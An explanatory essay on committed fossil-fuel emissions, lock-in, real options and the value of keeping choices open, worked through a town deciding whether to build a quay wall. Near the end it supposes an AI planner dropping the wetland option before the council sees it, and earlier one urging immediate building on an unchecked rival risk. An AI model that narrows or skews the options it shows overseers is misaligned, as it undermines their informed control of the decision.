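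Owners can still avoid some of the committed emissions by closing a plant early or running it less. Depending on how long equipment lasted and how much it was used, the total could have ranged from 226 to 1,479 billion tonnes, and five years more or less of operation changed it by about 70 to 100 billion. Keeping within the budget would have meant, for example, closing power plants and factories before they were 25 years old. In 2019 the obstacle to this was mostly cost. Power and industrial equipment accounted for 519 billion tonnes of the commitment but was worth only about $5 trillion, or roughly $10 per tonne. Replacing what it produced would have cost far more.

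Since then, the budget has almost run out. Indicators of Global Climate Change's *Summary of Key Findings* (2026) puts it at 130 billion tonnes from the start of 2026 for a 50% chance, or about three years of current emissions. Gulf News' *Fossil fuel emissions see rare decline* (2026), reporting on November's Global Carbon Budget, gives slightly more, at 150 billion tonnes, or less than four years of emissions. For an 83% chance, Climate Change Tracker's *Current Remaining Carbon Budget and Trajectory* (2026) gives 30 billion tonnes, which the world was due to use up this year.

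The 658 billion tonnes isn't directly comparable with these figures, because the equipment that existed in 2018 has already emitted part of that total. Fossil fuels now emit about 38 billion tonnes of CO2 a year. Even if the 2018 equipment had produced all of that in each of the eight years to 2025, which overstates its share, about 350 billion tonnes of its commitment would remain. This rough minimum is well over twice either estimate of the budget, and it excludes anything built since 2018.

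Counting emissions at the mine and the well gives a similar result. *Existing fossil fuel extraction would warm the world beyond 1.5 °C* estimates 936 billion tonnes of committed emissions from oil and gas fields and coal mines that were operating or under construction. This overlaps heavily with Tong and colleagues' total, since much of the coal from those mines goes to the power plants they counted. *Robust climate tests for fossil fuel supply under the Paris Agreement* (Horen Greenford, Lesk and colleagues, 2026) compares the 936 billion tonnes with the carbon budget remaining in 2018. The committed emissions are 1.6 times that budget as the UN's climate panel estimated it in 2021, and 2.2 times a 2025 estimate of it. The ratio rose only because scientists had revised the budget downwards, so the 1.5 °C goal was further out of reach than people had believed when they invested.

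Building a coal plant doesn't settle how much it will emit, because a plant that stands idle emits very little. *New coal plants hit '10-year' global high in 2025* (Lempriere, 2026) reports that the world added nearly 100 gigawatts (GW) of coal-fired capacity in 2025, yet the global coal fleet generated less electricity than the year before. If warming passes 1.5 °C, people might also bring it back down later by removing CO2 from the air. The 1.5 °C goal would then be recoverable in principle, but only after decades and at great expense, and many of those affected wouldn't accept that as reversal.

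### Gas plants for AI data centres

Developers are proposing gas plants in the United States specifically to supply AI data centres. Martos (2026), in an analysis for the research group Global Energy Monitor, counted 189 GW of capacity in development to power data centres directly, nearly double the figure six months earlier. Only 16.9 GW of it was under construction.

In *Data center gas plants to boost U.S. power emissions by 20%*, Day and Chediak (2026) estimated the emissions from a somewhat different list of 99 planned plants with a combined capacity of 126 GW. If the plants ran 60% of the time, they would emit about 318 million tonnes of CO2 a year, a fifth of what the US power industry emits now. Argus Media reports a much higher estimate from the Environmental Integrity Project, a campaign group, of 662 million tonnes of greenhouse gases a year from 74 plants with a combined capacity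 of 143 GW. Running the plants in the first estimate nonstop would raise their emissions to about 530 million tonnes, which would close much of the gap.

At Day and Chediak's emission rate and over Tong and colleagues' 40-year lifetime, the 16.9 GW under construction would emit about 1.7 billion tonnes, a little over 1% of the 130 billion tonnes left in the budget. All 189 GW would emit about 19 billion tonnes, or 15%. These estimates are crude. They leave out methane leaks, which would raise the climate impact, and the power that data centres would otherwise have drawn from the grid, some of which would also have come from gas.

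The 1% figure covers what developers have started to build, while the 15% figure covers what they have announced. More than nine-tenths of the capacity is still a plan in Rosenhead's sense. Martos found that over half of the data-centre projects name no turbine or engine manufacturer and that nearly a quarter have no start year. Rives and Dlin (2026) report that plans for new US fossil-fuel plants lost momentum in the second quarter of the year. For many of these projects, the binding step may be the equipment order, which comes well before construction starts.

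Developers in a hurry are also choosing plants that emit more per unit of electricity. Efficient combined-cycle plants need turbines with multi-year waiting lists, so developers are turning to engines and simpler turbines that they can install sooner. Such plants make up nearly half of the data-centre proposals. If demand for AI holds up, a turbine shortage of a few years could result in higher-emitting equipment that runs for decades. If demand doesn't hold up, the owners will have spent money on plants with no customers. Martos raised both possibilities in Global Energy Monitor's *Betting big on data centers*.

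### The case against lock-in

Arthur's best-known example is the QWERTY keyboard. Christopher Sholes arranged the letters in 1873 to stop the typing bars from jamming, and the Remington factory made about 1,000 machines. Employers bought them, typists learned the layout, teachers taught it, and other manufacturers copied it. Arthur cites a report that a rival layout introduced by August Dvorak in 1932 is 35% faster.

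The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis re-examined the evidence for the Dvorak keyboard's advantage over QWERTY in a 1990 article, *The Fable of the Keys*. The main evidence was a US Navy study from the 1940s, which they found to be badly designed and possibly biased, since Dvorak had links to it. A test for the US government in 1956 found no good reason to retrain typists. QWERTY, the standard example of an inferior technology winning, may therefore not be inferior.

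In 1995, Liebowitz and Margolis distinguished three claims about early choices that people often confuse. An early choice can have lasting effects without doing any harm, like which side of the road to drive on. It can prove regrettable because of something nobody knew at the time. Or it can be an avoidable mistake, where people knew of a better option that was worth its cost and still failed to take it. Only the avoidable mistake counts against markets, and Liebowitz and Margolis argued that convincing cases are rare. The owner of a much better technology can make money by getting people to switch, for instance by lending out machines or training users for free. Arthur's model excludes this by assuming that nobody owns the technologies.

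This is a good objection where someone owns the alternative. It has less force for the town's wetland, because nobody can recoup the cost of a marsh from its benefits to birds. Liebowitz and Margolis were also asking a different question from the one an approver faces. If the town builds a wall and learns ten years later that it wanted a marsh, they could fairly call the wall a reasonable decision, given what the council knew, but the marsh would still be gone. Most of the losses an approver can hope to prevent are like this one, regrettable but nobody's fault.

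Donald Davis and David Weinstein's 2002 study of Japanese cities challenges the idea of lock-in more directly. After the Allied bombing of the Second World War, the typical city regained its former relative size within about 15 years, and Hiroshima and Nagasaki also recovered. People move to cities largely because other people are already there, which suggests path dependence. If that were the whole explanation, lightly damaged cities should have permanently overtaken the ruined ones. Davis and Weinstein concluded that the advantages of a location largely determine where cities grow, while the benefits of crowding together affect how large they get.

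The bombing was an incomplete test. It destroyed buildings and killed a great many people, but it left property claims, many transport routes and the survivors' knowledge of where their city had been. Those could have guided people back even to a site with no natural advantage. The study is strong evidence that physical capital alone didn't hold Japanese cities in place, but weaker evidence about the role of people's knowledge and contractual commitments.

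### Telling lock-in from persistence

Infrastructure can last for a century because it is still the best option. If the people approving a plan mistake this for lock-in, they will pay to preserve alternatives that nobody needs. They can also make the opposite mistake of thinking that locked-in infrastructure has lasted on merit, and will then assume that the town can change course at any time.

The Japanese evidence suggests asking what people would do if the thing disappeared. If a storm destroyed the quay wall and the town would pay to rebuild it after comparing it afresh with the other ends, the wall was probably there on its merits. If the town would choose housing instead, it had been keeping the port because of sunk costs. The test works poorly for network effects, because a town that lost its railway siding would rebuild it to the same gauge to match the rest of the network, whether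 or not that gauge was a good one. In such cases, it helps to ask what all the users would choose if they could switch together.

Responses to modest incentives can also help show whether the town is locked in. If a small grant or a slightly lower rent draws some firms away from the port, workable alternatives still exist. Lock-in is more likely if only a very large payment would move anyone, and if that payment grows each year. The town could check by estimating each year what it would cost to end the lease and compensate everyone who relies on it. A flat estimate suggests an ordinary expense, but one that doubles between the second year and the fourth is a warning, at a time when the town may still be able to afford to act.

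A lack of complaints proves little, since people who wanted something else may have left, like the fishing crews who sold their boats. The council can later check whether this happened if its list of acceptable ends records who wanted each one.

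## Weighing the value of waiting against its cost

A step that is hard to undo may still be worth taking. The town, for example, may have good reasons to build the quay wall this year even though it will lose the wetland. The usual test for an investment is whether its *net present value* is positive. This is its expected benefits minus its costs, with later money counting for less than money today. But if the town can't undo a step and could take it later, taking it now may be a mistake even if it passes this test.

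### Why a positive expected value isn't enough

Suppose the quay costs 100 million and will be worth either 300 million or nothing, with equal chances. The outcome depends on which regional port a shipping line chooses within the next five years, and the line will choose whether or not the town has built by then. The alternative to building now is the five-year lease, which in this example breaks even. The council values money five years away at 0.9 of the same sum today, a *discount factor* equivalent to interest of about 2% a year. The town's figures below are in millions.

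Building the quay now costs 100 and has an even chance of returning 300, so it is worth 50 on average and passes the usual test. If the town instead waits and builds only if the shipping line comes, it has an even chance of gaining 200, which is worth 100 on average and 90 after discounting. Waiting is therefore worth 40 more than building now.

Waiting five years lets the town avoid building a wall that nobody uses, though the quay itself would be no better for the delay. Building now carries an even chance of wasting 100, an expected loss of 50, which waiting removes. But waiting also delays the town's profit by five years, which costs it 10.

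The usual test misses this because it compares building now with never building. That is the right comparison if the town has to decide now or never. *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (Pindyck, 1990) makes the same point with a factory that costs $800 and makes one widget a year forever. Widgets sell for $100 today, but from next year the price will be either $150 or $50 for good, with equal chances. At 10% interest, building now is worth $300, while waiting a year is worth $386. Unlike the quay, the factory earns money in its first year whatever happens later. If it cost less than $642, those first sales would outweigh the benefit of avoiding a mistake, and the owner should build at once.

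The case for waiting doesn't depend on a dislike of risk. Pindyck shows that an owner who insured against the price change by locking in today's price through the futures market would still get only $300 by building now.

The figure of 90 for the town may be too low, because it counts only the port. The wall would also close off housing, the solar park and the wetland. Suppose that if the shipping line goes elsewhere, the town could build a solar park worth 40 more than it costs. Waiting would then be worth 108, while building the wall immediately would still be worth 50. If planners value only the end they propose, they leave out the value of the other options that the first step closes off.

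### The two-period model

Arrow and Fisher worked out the general argument in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), and the economist Claude Henry published a similar one the same year. Michael Hanemann later put it into clearer notation. In the model, the owner of a piece of wild land decides now, and again later, whether to develop it or leave it alone. Development is permanent, so an owner who develops now has nothing left to decide. The owner doesn't yet know how the later benefits of developing and preserving the land will compare, but finds out before the second decision. In the basic model, the owner learns this whether or not they develop.

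Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, compares several values that differ in whether the owner can act later and whether they expect to know more by then. For the quay, they are:

| Course of action | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Never build | no cost and no benefit | 0 |
| Build now | ½ × 300 − 100 | 50 |
| Wait, then decide without having learned anything | 0.9 × 50 | 45 |
| Wait, learn, then decide | 0.9 × (½ × 200 + ½ × 0) | 90 |

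The last two rows differ only in the order of averaging and maximizing. Here B(x) is the later benefit of choice x, and E is the average over the possible outcomes. An owner who learns nothing makes the choice with the highest average benefit, which is max E[B(x)]. An owner who learns the outcome first makes the best choice in each case, for an average benefit of E[max B(x)]. The second figure is never smaller, because an owner who learns the outcome can still make the choice with the highest average.

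Three differences between the rows matter for the decision:

- Net present value is building now minus never building: 50 − 0 = 50.
- *Simple option value* is waiting without learning minus never building: 45 − 0 = 45.
- *Quasi-option value* is waiting and learning minus waiting without learning: 90 − 45 = 45.

Simple option value is what it is worth to be able to build later, even if the council will know no more than it does today. Quasi-option value is the gain from being able to learn before deciding, given that the town puts off the irreversible step. Traeger's rule is to act now only if:

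net present value > quasi-option value + simple option value

The two option values add up to the value of waiting minus the value of never building. Net present value is the value of building now minus the value of never building. The rule therefore compares building now with waiting. For the quay, 50 is less than 90, so the town should wait.

Leaving out simple option value would change the answer here. A council that compared the net present value of 50 with only the quasi-option value of 45 would build, and would be 40 worse off on average than if it waited. It would be wrongly treating the whole 50 as lost if it doesn't build today, when it could still get 45 by building later.

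### Real options

Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck approached the same problem through finance. A *real option* is the right, but not the obligation, to make an investment later. It resembles a call option, which gives its holder the right to buy a share at a set price. Investing uses up the right, so Pindyck counts its value as part of the cost. In the factory example, the right to invest is worth $386. This brings the full cost of building now to $1,186, which is more than the factory's $1,100 value.

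Dixit and Pindyck's option value, as Traeger sets it out, is the best the town can do if it can wait, minus the best it can do if it must decide now or never. For the quay, this is 90 − 50 = 40. If the option value is positive, the town should wait. If it is zero, the usual test gives the right answer.

The 40 is also the most the town should give up to wait and learn, whether in lost fees, a higher building cost or payments to forecasters. The quasi-option value of 45 would be too much, because it measures what learning adds for a town that is going to wait anyway, and a town that expected to learn nothing would build now and get 50. Fisher and Hanemann (1989), in *Option Value*, prove the general result that quasi-option value is at least as large as the value of information to someone who is also free to act now.

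The term "option value" is confusing because it has more than one meaning. Fisher and Hanemann use it for quasi-option value, while OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter on cost-benefit analysis, describes a different "option value" that arises from people's dislike of risk. An approver who finds the term in a plan should ask which two courses of action the planner compared to get the number.

### How large are option values?

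Fisher and Hanemann give an example based on a wild relative of maize that grows in the mountains of Jalisco, Mexico. Farmers have to sow maize every year, but this grass regrows by itself, so it might be possible to use it to breed a perennial maize that is cheaper to grow. Developing the land would destroy the grass. Fisher and Hanemann assumed a 25% chance that preserving the grass would pay off at all, with annual benefits of up to $6.82 billion, and a 90% chance that development would pay off, with benefits of up to $7 billion.

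The expected later benefits are then $0.763 billion for preservation and $3.111 billion for development. Although the figure for development is about four times as large, preserving the land for now still has a quasi-option value of $0.328 billion, because the grass might turn out to be worth more than whatever replaced it. The owner should develop now only if the immediate benefits of development exceed those of preservation by more than $0.328 billion. In Traeger's terms, the simple option value is the $2.348 billion gap between the two expected benefits. Net present value includes the same gap, so it cancels out, leaving the quasi-option value as the threshold for developing now.

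The numbers are largely invented, and Fisher and Hanemann admit to "cheating", since people had already found the grass. Still, the example shows that an unlikely end can be worth keeping open for a while. But the option value is only about a tenth of what development is expected to bring later, and a large enough immediate benefit would justify developing the land.

Evidence from real decisions is scarce. A 2002 study of forests in Costa Rica by Bulte and colleagues, described in the OECD chapter, found that uncertainty about the forest's value justified conserving more of it, but that this mattered considerably less than ordinary valuation questions, such as how to count benefits to the rest of the world. By contrast, a survey about Clear Lake in Iowa found a large effect. It asked 158 people about paying for cleaner water now, when they could instead wait a year and learn more about what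 it would be worth to them. The price they put on losing the chance to learn was more than 75% of their average willingness to pay. The survey was small and the payments were hypothetical, but together the two studies give no reason to assume that option value is always large or always negligible.

### When the value of a project keeps changing

In the quay example, one announcement resolves all the uncertainty, but more often information arrives gradually and some uncertainty always remains. McDonald and Siegel studied this case, and Pindyck works through their model. A firm can pay a fixed cost I at any time for a project worth V. V moves up and down at random, as a share price does, and its *volatility* σ measures the typical size of these movements in a year. The interest rate is r. The *payout rate* δ is the finished project's yearly income as a share of its value. The firm goes without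 this income while it waits.

The firm should invest once V reaches a threshold V*:

V* = I × β / (β − 1)

β = ½ − (r − δ)/σ² + √([(r − δ)/σ² − ½]² + 2r/σ²)

The first formula comes from two conditions at the threshold V*. The right to invest is worth aV^β, where a is a constant. First, at V* this must equal the profit from investing, V* − I, because the firm is indifferent there between investing and waiting. Second, the two values must rise at the same rate there, or the firm could do better with a different threshold. The profit rises by 1 for each extra 1 of V, so the value of the right must too, which makes the right worth V*/β at the threshold. Setting V*/β equal to V* − I gives the formula.

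Take a volatility of 20%, with interest and payout rates both at 4%. Then σ² is 0.04, the terms with r − δ disappear, and 2r/σ² is 2. This makes β equal to ½ + √(¼ + 2), which is 2, so V* is 2I. The firm should wait until the project is worth twice what it costs. McDonald and Siegel (1982), in *The Value of Waiting to Invest*, also found that waiting for a factor of two could be right for "surprisingly reasonable parameter values". Other values give different thresholds, as these examples with 4% interest show:

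| Volatility | Payout rate | Value at which to invest, as a multiple of cost |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4% | 1.4 |
| 20% | 4% | 2.0 |
| 30% | 4% | 2.8 |
| 20% | 8% | 1.4 |

More volatility makes the right to invest more valuable and gives its owner more reason to wait before using it. Pindyck uses this to explain why oil companies in the mid-1980s, when oil prices had fallen and seemed harder to predict, paid more than ever for offshore leases but spent less on developing them. A higher payout rate lowers the threshold for investing, because the firm loses more income by waiting. *A Markup Interpretation of Optimal Rules for Irreversible Investment* (Dixit, Pindyck and Sodal, 1997) describes the choice as a trade-off in which waiting brings a larger net benefit but delays it.

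Suppose the value of the town's quay moved in this way, starting at its average of 150, with 20% volatility and 4% rates. The threshold would be 200, so the town should still wait. But the right to build would be worth 56, only 6 more than the 50 from building now. Waiting gains the town 40 when the shipping line's announcement resolves the uncertainty. If the quay's value had no tendency to rise or fall, there would also be a one-in-four chance that it never reached 200 and the town never built.

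How uncertainty ends may therefore matter as much to an approver as how large it is. Waiting can be very valuable if a particular event will answer the main question by a known date, but if the forecast will just drift, starting somewhat too early may do little harm.

The formula's result is more precise than its inputs justify. Pindyck's main derivation assumes that investors can trade an asset whose price moves exactly with the project's value, so that the market puts a price on the risk. That may be roughly true of an oil field, but no traded asset tracks the value of a marsh. The council therefore has to pick a discount rate, and Pindyck says that no theory gives the correct one without restrictive assumptions about what the decision-makers want.

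### When the town should build now

The case for waiting also depends on the other numbers in the quay example. Each row of this table changes one of them and leaves the rest alone:

| What changes | Original figure | Build now if the new figure is |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the shipping line comes | 50% | above 83% |
| Interest rate per year | about 2% | above 15% |
| Cost of the wall, now and later | 100 | below 27 |
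| Cost of the wall in five years only | 100 | above 189 |
| Money the town could recover from a failed quay in five years | 0 | above 89 |
| Chance of losing the site while waiting | 0% | above 44% |
| Reliability of what the town learns | 100% | below 70% |

Most of these changes would have to be large to justify building now. A council that is two-thirds sure of its shipping line should still wait, and so should one that expects the wall to cost 50% more in five years. The case for waiting depends heavily on irreversibility, as the row on recoverable money shows. If the town could sell a failed quay for nearly what it paid, it would have little reason to put off building.

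If p is the chance of losing the site, waiting is worth 90 × (1 − p), which falls to 50 when p is 44%. Spread evenly over the lease, that is about 11% a year. Pindyck gives the examples of a patent or mineral lease about to expire and a rival about to enter a market with room for only one firm.

The risk from a rival needs separate treatment because a rival is most likely to appear when the project is a good one. Suppose the neighbouring town will consider building its own port only if the shipping line decides to come to the area. Losing the site to a storm does no harm in the half of cases where the port would have failed anyway, but the neighbour would take the port only when it was worth having. An overall risk of 22% from the neighbour therefore weakens the case for waiting as much as a 44% risk from storms. It is also easy to claim that a rival might build first, and the claim is hard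 to check. If an AI planner recommends building at once for this reason, the council should ask where the probability came from and what the planner would recommend if it were half as high.

The last row is about what the town learns. If it learns nothing, waiting is worth only 45, and the town should build now, which is worth 50. Postponing a decision therefore has little justification unless one can name what one expects to find out. The OECD chapter likewise concludes that delay gains nothing if it can't resolve the ignorance. A weak forecast may be no better than none. Suppose the council commissions one that is right 60% of the time. After a pessimistic forecast, the shipping line would still have a 40% chance of coming, which would make the quay worth 120 on average. Since the quay costs 100, the town would build it whatever the forecast, and waiting would gain nothing. Forecasts start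 to affect the decision when they are right more than two-thirds of the time, and they justify the delay at about 70%.

Sometimes people can learn only by acting. The shipping line might refuse to consider the town until it sees a wall, and then five years of leasing would teach the council nothing about freight. Economists call this *dependent learning*. *Information and the Dynamics of Environmental Protection* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1986) points out that it can work in either direction. People learn more by acting if the main uncertainty is about what happens when they act, and more by leaving things alone if it is about what happens when they don't.

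The argument that the town will learn by building is weaker than it sounds, because whatever the town finds out after paying for the wall can only help with later decisions, such as whether to add a second berth. A temporary jetty that tested demand would be more useful, if the shipping line took it seriously. The council may also want to wait to find out what residents want from the shore. This is harder to include in the calculation because their wishes can change with what the town does.

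### When delay is irreversible too

The example so far assumes that the shore will be the same at the end of the lease. Suppose instead that storms might wash it away, and that the same storms would do 50 million in damage to homes that the wall would have protected. The storm risk at which the town should build immediately then falls from 44% to 30%. The lease's full marks in the table of ends, in the section on first steps, would also be wrong if the sea were carrying off the mud that the wetland needs.

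Fisher and Hanemann studied decisions of this kind using the example of polluted lakes. As pollution falls, algae remain more abundant than they were at the same level of pollution when it was rising, because they retain and recycle nutrients. Trout may take many years to recover, or may never return if another fish has taken their place. Fisher and Hanemann call a period *critical* if an authority that fails to control pollution during it could never expect control to be worthwhile later.

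In a critical period, when inaction would make damage permanent, the prospect of learning is a reason to act. If an authority controls pollution now and later finds the lake was in no danger, it can let factories resume, but if it lets the lake die, it can't use anything it learns afterwards. The conclusion is weaker if the damage becomes permanent only after a further delay, because the authority then has some time to learn and still act. The value of information could then favour either choice, as it can when the damage is temporary. An approver who hears that "inaction is irreversible" should therefore ask when it becomes so.

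In climate policy, both action and delay have irreversible effects. *Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities* (Kolstad, 1996) describes how these give a society that expects to learn more opposing reasons for what to do now. It might emit less to avoid lasting damage, or invest less in pollution control to avoid buying equipment it turns out not to need. In an earlier model of Kolstad's, faster learning lowered initial emissions if all the policy's costs were recoverable, but could raise or lower them if some were not.

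In *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy*, Pindyck (1998; journal version 2000) uses the term "sunk benefit", the counterpart of a sunk cost, for the lasting damage that a policy prevents. In one example, a $2 billion policy permanently ends emissions of 300,000 tons of a pollutant a year. About 2% of the accumulated pollutant disappears each year, and each remaining ton does $20 of damage a year. The cost of that damage has a volatility of 20%, and the interest rate is 4%.

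Without uncertainty, the policy would be worth adopting once the damage reached $16 per ton. At $20, the policy prevents damage worth $2.5 billion, for a net benefit of $0.5 billion. But the option to adopt it later is worth more, $0.78 billion, so society should wait until the damage reaches $32. In Pindyck's models, more uncertainty always led to more delay, even though the pollution was also long-lasting, because adopting the policy commits society to its whole cost at once, while waiting a little longer adds only a little more pollution. Pindyck acknowledges that treating the entire cost as unrecoverable may be extreme.

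In *Pollution Reduction, Environmental Uncertainty, and the Irreversibility Effect*, Saphores and Carr reached the opposite conclusion for large uncertainty. In their models, the amount of pollution in the environment fluctuates at random and harm rises faster than the amount, so fluctuations increase the average harm. For example, if harm is the square of the amount, a steady level of 10 does harm of 100, while a level that is 5 half the time and 15 the other half does an average of 125. They found that small uncertainty could favour either earlier or later action. With enough uncertainty, society should cut emissions immediately, because the expected harm grows with uncertainty while the cost of the cut stays the same.

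Pindyck also tried a version with random pollution levels and harm that rises with their square, and still found that uncertainty favoured delay. In that version, the fluctuations are equally large however much pollution there is, so cutting emissions doesn't reduce the extra harm they do. In Saphores and Carr's model, the fluctuations grow with the amount of pollution, so cutting emissions reduces both the fluctuations and the extra harm.

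An approver therefore has to know what is uncertain before treating uncertainty as a reason to wait or to act. If the council doubts that ships will come, it has a reason to wait, because the town can find out before it spends the money. Uncertainty about how violent the storms will be may favour building sooner, if the wall would limit the damage from the worst of them.

### Does better information always favour waiting?

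It seems natural that the more someone expects to learn, the more they should hold back today. *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty* (Epstein, 1980) compares people who are equally unsure today but expect to learn different amounts before their next decision. If an irreversible choice is all or nothing, and waiting is right for someone who expects to learn a little, then waiting is also right for someone who expects to learn a lot. Epstein also proved that a planner who can turn any share of an area of farmland into highways, but can't turn highways back into farms, should pave less land at first if they expect to learn more.

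Expecting to learn more later can be a reason to keep less in reserve, as a simple problem about saving shows. Someone divides their wealth between three periods and can't recover what they spend in the first. Before deciding how much to save in the second, they learn something about the return on those savings. Better information lets them make better use of whatever they have kept, which is a reason to keep more. But it also means they can expect to be better off later, which is a reason to spend more now.

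Which effect is larger depends on the person's *relative risk aversion*, R, which measures how strongly they dislike risking a given share of their wealth. If R is below 1, the prospect of better information leads them to save more. If R is above 1, they spend more now, and if it is exactly 1, the prospect makes no difference. Epstein found a similar ambiguity for a firm that must order machines before it knows the price it will get for its output.

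Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000) found a related condition for goods whose use may cause harm later, such as fossil fuels. The prospect of scientific progress justifies earlier prevention only if people's *prudence* is more than twice their absolute risk aversion. Prudence measures how strongly uncertainty about the future leads someone to save, and absolute risk aversion measures the dislike of risking a fixed sum. For the preferences in Epstein's saving problem, prudence at wealth w is (R + 1)/w and absolute risk aversion is R/w, so the condition becomes R + 1 > 2R, or R < 1, the same threshold Epstein found.

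Economists disagree about how much these exceptions matter. Narain, Hanemann and Fisher argue in *The Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty and the Irreversibility Effect* that the prospect of learning favours caution in more situations than most economists recognise, and that Epstein's test covers more cases than he thought. Hanemann (1989) warns in *Information and the concept of option value* that some results about option value need changing when an owner can develop part of the land and leave the rest.

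The full quay wall is all or nothing, so expecting to learn more can only strengthen the town's case for waiting. Deciding how much of its savings to spend on the shore this year is closer to Epstein's saving problem. If the planner proposed a shorter wall costing a third of the town's savings, the council couldn't assume that expecting better forecasts was a reason to spend less.

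## Choosing when the ends themselves are undecided

In the quay example, waiting was valuable because the council would learn whether a shipping line was coming. Nobody disputed that a busy port would be worth 300 million and an unused one nothing. Standard option pricing also assumes a fixed measure of success, usually money, and treats only the amount as uncertain. But a council planning 20 years ahead may know how many ships, families and wading birds each plan would bring, and still not know which of them the town will care about most by then.

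### What a set of ends is worth

In *On Flexibility of Future Preference* (1962, published in 1964), Koopmans tried to formalise this kind of doubt. At a later meeting on development planning, Koopmans described a decision-maker who gives up some satisfaction now to "leave open more doors in the future". Such a planner might buy equipment that can make many kinds of goods, although specialised equipment would be cheaper if anyone knew which goods people would want. Koopmans thought the idea mattered in practice but was hard to formalise, and admitted that the 1962 attempt hadn't got very far.

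Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, split the decision into two stages. A person first picks a set of options and later picks one option from it. Kreps assumed that a set is at least as good as any smaller set inside it, and allowed two sets together to be better than either alone. People who knew their future taste would never value the combination more highly, because they would already know which set held the option they were going to pick. With one further condition, Kreps showed that such people behave as if they had a list of possible later tastes and valued each set by its best option under each taste:

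value of set A = the sum, over all tastes s, of p(s) × max u(a, s)

Here p(s) is the probability of taste s, u(a, s) is what end a is worth to someone with that taste, and the maximum is over the ends in A.

This example uses only three of the town's ends: the port, housing and the wetland. The town will come to favour one of them, and each is equally likely. The favourite will be worth 90 and each of the other two 30. The town will learn which one it favours before it has to choose among the ends that are left.

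| First step | Ends left | If the town favours the port | If it favours housing | If it favours the wetland | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quay wall | port | 90 | 30 | 30 | 50 |
| Road and drains | port, housing | 90 | 90 | 30 | 70 |
| Five-year lease | port, housing, wetland | 90 | 90 | 90 | 90 |

If the council had to choose an end today, all three would be equally good, since each has an average value of 50. The lease is still worth 40 more than the quay. As with quasi-option value, this gain comes from making the best choice in each case before averaging, but here the council is learning what people want.

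The lease's 90 depends on the residents coming to want the same end. If three equal groups want different ends and never change their minds, the town will still have to pick one when the lease expires. One group will get 90 and the other two 30, an average of 50, so the five-year lease will have gained the town nothing. Keeping options open helps people who are undecided but doesn't settle a permanent disagreement.

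### Which ends are worth keeping open?

Suppose the road also left room for an oil terminal worth 20 whatever the town's tastes. The town would always have another option worth at least 30, so it would never choose the terminal, and the road would still be worth 70. The robustness ratio counts ends, so it would give the road credit for the terminal if the terminal met the minimum standard for an acceptable end.

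An end can be worth keeping even if it is nobody's favourite. Suppose a solar park would be worth 60 whatever the town came to want. If the town could still afford one after building the quay, the quay's value would rise from 50 to 70, because people who didn't want a port would have something better to fall back on. It would add 10 to the road and nothing to the lease, which already keeps everyone's favourite. Under Kreps's further condition, an option that adds nothing to a set also adds nothing to any larger set that includes the first. A fallback is therefore most useful when the first step has closed many other ends.

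It is harder to say where the probabilities should come from. Suppose a second council gives the wetland taste a 20% chance and the other two 40% each, but thinks that people who came to favour the wetland would feel everything twice as strongly, at 180 and 60. Its values for the three steps would be 60, 84 and 108, each 1.2 times the original. The two councils would make the same choices, so nobody could tell from them how likely each council thought each taste was.

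Later work reduced this ambiguity. In *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space*, Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (2001) let people choose among sets that include gambles, and proved that the list of possible later tastes is then essentially unique. In *Preference for Flexibility and Random Choice*, Ahn and Sarver (2013) combined people's choices of sets with their later choices from those sets, which identifies the probability and strength of each taste. Their method can also reveal that someone overlooked a taste. A shore resident, for example, might see no loss in draining the marsh in year one, then petition for a nature reserve in year ten.

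People may want flexibility even when they can't describe what they might later want. Nehring (1999), in *Preference for Flexibility in a Savage Framework*, interprets the preference for larger sets of options partly as a response to such unforeseen possibilities. This gives a council some reason to leave a stretch of shore unbuilt even if nobody can name a use for it. But the council can't quantify that reason by listing possible future tastes, because the list would omit the unforeseen tastes that matter here.

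### When uncertain tastes are no reason to conserve

The chance that future people will care more about nature doesn't by itself justify the town preserving more of it now. Beltratti, Chichilnisky and Heal (1998) found this in *Uncertain Future Preferences and Conservation*. In their first model, society uses up a fixed stock of a resource such as oil. At some unknown date, people's tastes change once and for all, and each unit they use becomes worth either more or less by a fixed proportion. If the possible rises and falls average out, society should use the resource exactly as it would if tastes were never going to change. It should conserve more only if the value is expected to rise on average.

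A simplified version with two periods shows why. Suppose people have 100 tonnes to divide between now and later, and the benefit in each period is the logarithm of the amount used. Later users will value their share either 50% more or 50% less. If the chances are equal, the average multiplier on the later benefit is 1 and the best plan saves 50 tonnes. If the chance of a rise is 60%, the average multiplier is 1.1 and the best plan saves about 52 tonnes. But later users will use everything they inherit whichever way tastes go. There is no gain from keeping the choice open, because learning their taste can't improve anyone's decision.

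The shore is different because a change of taste would change which end the town chooses. The average taste there is perfectly balanced, yet the lease is worth far more than the quay. Beltratti and colleagues conclude that uncertainty about future preferences isn't by itself a motive for conservation, but their conclusion covers only uncertainty about how strongly people will want something, not about which of several things they will want.

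In the second model, people also value the resource for its own sake, as they might a standing forest, and only this part of its value can change. Society then keeps some of the forest permanently. Uncertainty can raise or lower the amount kept. If there is only a small chance that people will come to care more about the forest, society keeps less than it would if tastes were fixed. This is because felling a lot at once brings diminishing returns, so people who expect to care less later have a reason to start cutting early.

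An approver who wants to preserve nature for future generations may therefore need an argument about which way tastes are heading. Summers and Zeckhauser (2008) offer a possible one in *Policymaking for posterity*. They argue that future generations' greater wealth may strengthen the case for preserving environmental amenities, contrary to the usual view that richer descendants need less help from us.

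### Do options matter in themselves?

On Kreps's account, options are valuable only because somebody might use them. If the residents were certain to want the port, they would lose nothing by closing off housing and the wetland. In *Freedom of Choice*, Sen (1987) questions this way of thinking, which is standard in economics. By this standard, a shopper who could buy only the goods they would have chosen anyway is no worse off, even though they no longer have a choice. Sen suggests that freedom may be valuable in itself as well as useful for getting other things.

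In *Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing*, Foster (2010) gives the example of Jill, a graduate who becomes a teacher. Her society had removed civil engineering, the job she preferred, from her options because it considered engineering unsuitable for women. Foster thinks learning this could change our judgment of the outcome, even if she would have become a teacher anyway. An AI planner could put the town in a similar position by dropping the wetland before the council saw the options. The council would have a legitimate complaint even if it would have rejected the wetland.

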